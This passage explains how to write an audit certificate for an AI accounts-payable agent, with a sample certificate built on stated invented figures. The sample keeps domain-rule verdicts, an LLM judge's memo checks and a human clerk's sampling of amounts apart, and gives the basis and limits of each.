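A certificate that says only "passed" invites readers to assume that the work was good. A better one keeps the verdicts on the domain apart from the evidence on quality, and gives the basis for each. With invented figures, the accounts-payable certificate for May could read:

> **Accounts-payable agent, 1 to 31 May, 400 invoices**
>
> 1. We checked the agent's log against version 3 of the domain specification, which the head of finance approved on 28 April. The log matches the payment system's own list of drafts. Our outside accountant has held the log's final fingerprint since 31 May. The checker's code is attached.
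> 2. Under the explicit rules, the agent's work on 399 invoices was in domain. Its work on invoice 2377 is indeterminate, because the supplier lookup timed out and we have no copy of that day's register.
> 3. A language model judged whether each memo was about its invoice. It flagged 14 memos, and a clerk read them and found them all on topic. In its last held-out test the model missed 6 of 100 off-topic memos, so it may have missed some here. Its version, instructions and thresholds are attached.
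> 4. Points 2 and 3 are not evidence that the agent drafted the right amounts, that the goods arrived or that the memos are useful.
> 5. A senior clerk checked the amounts in a random sample of 100 drafts against the invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, and found 3 errors. If the clerk's judgements are correct, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 8% of the drafts in May had the wrong amount. Nobody has assessed the usefulness of the memos.
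> 6. These results apply only to May. The error rates in points 3 and 5 may not hold if the agent's model, the judge or the mix of invoices changes.
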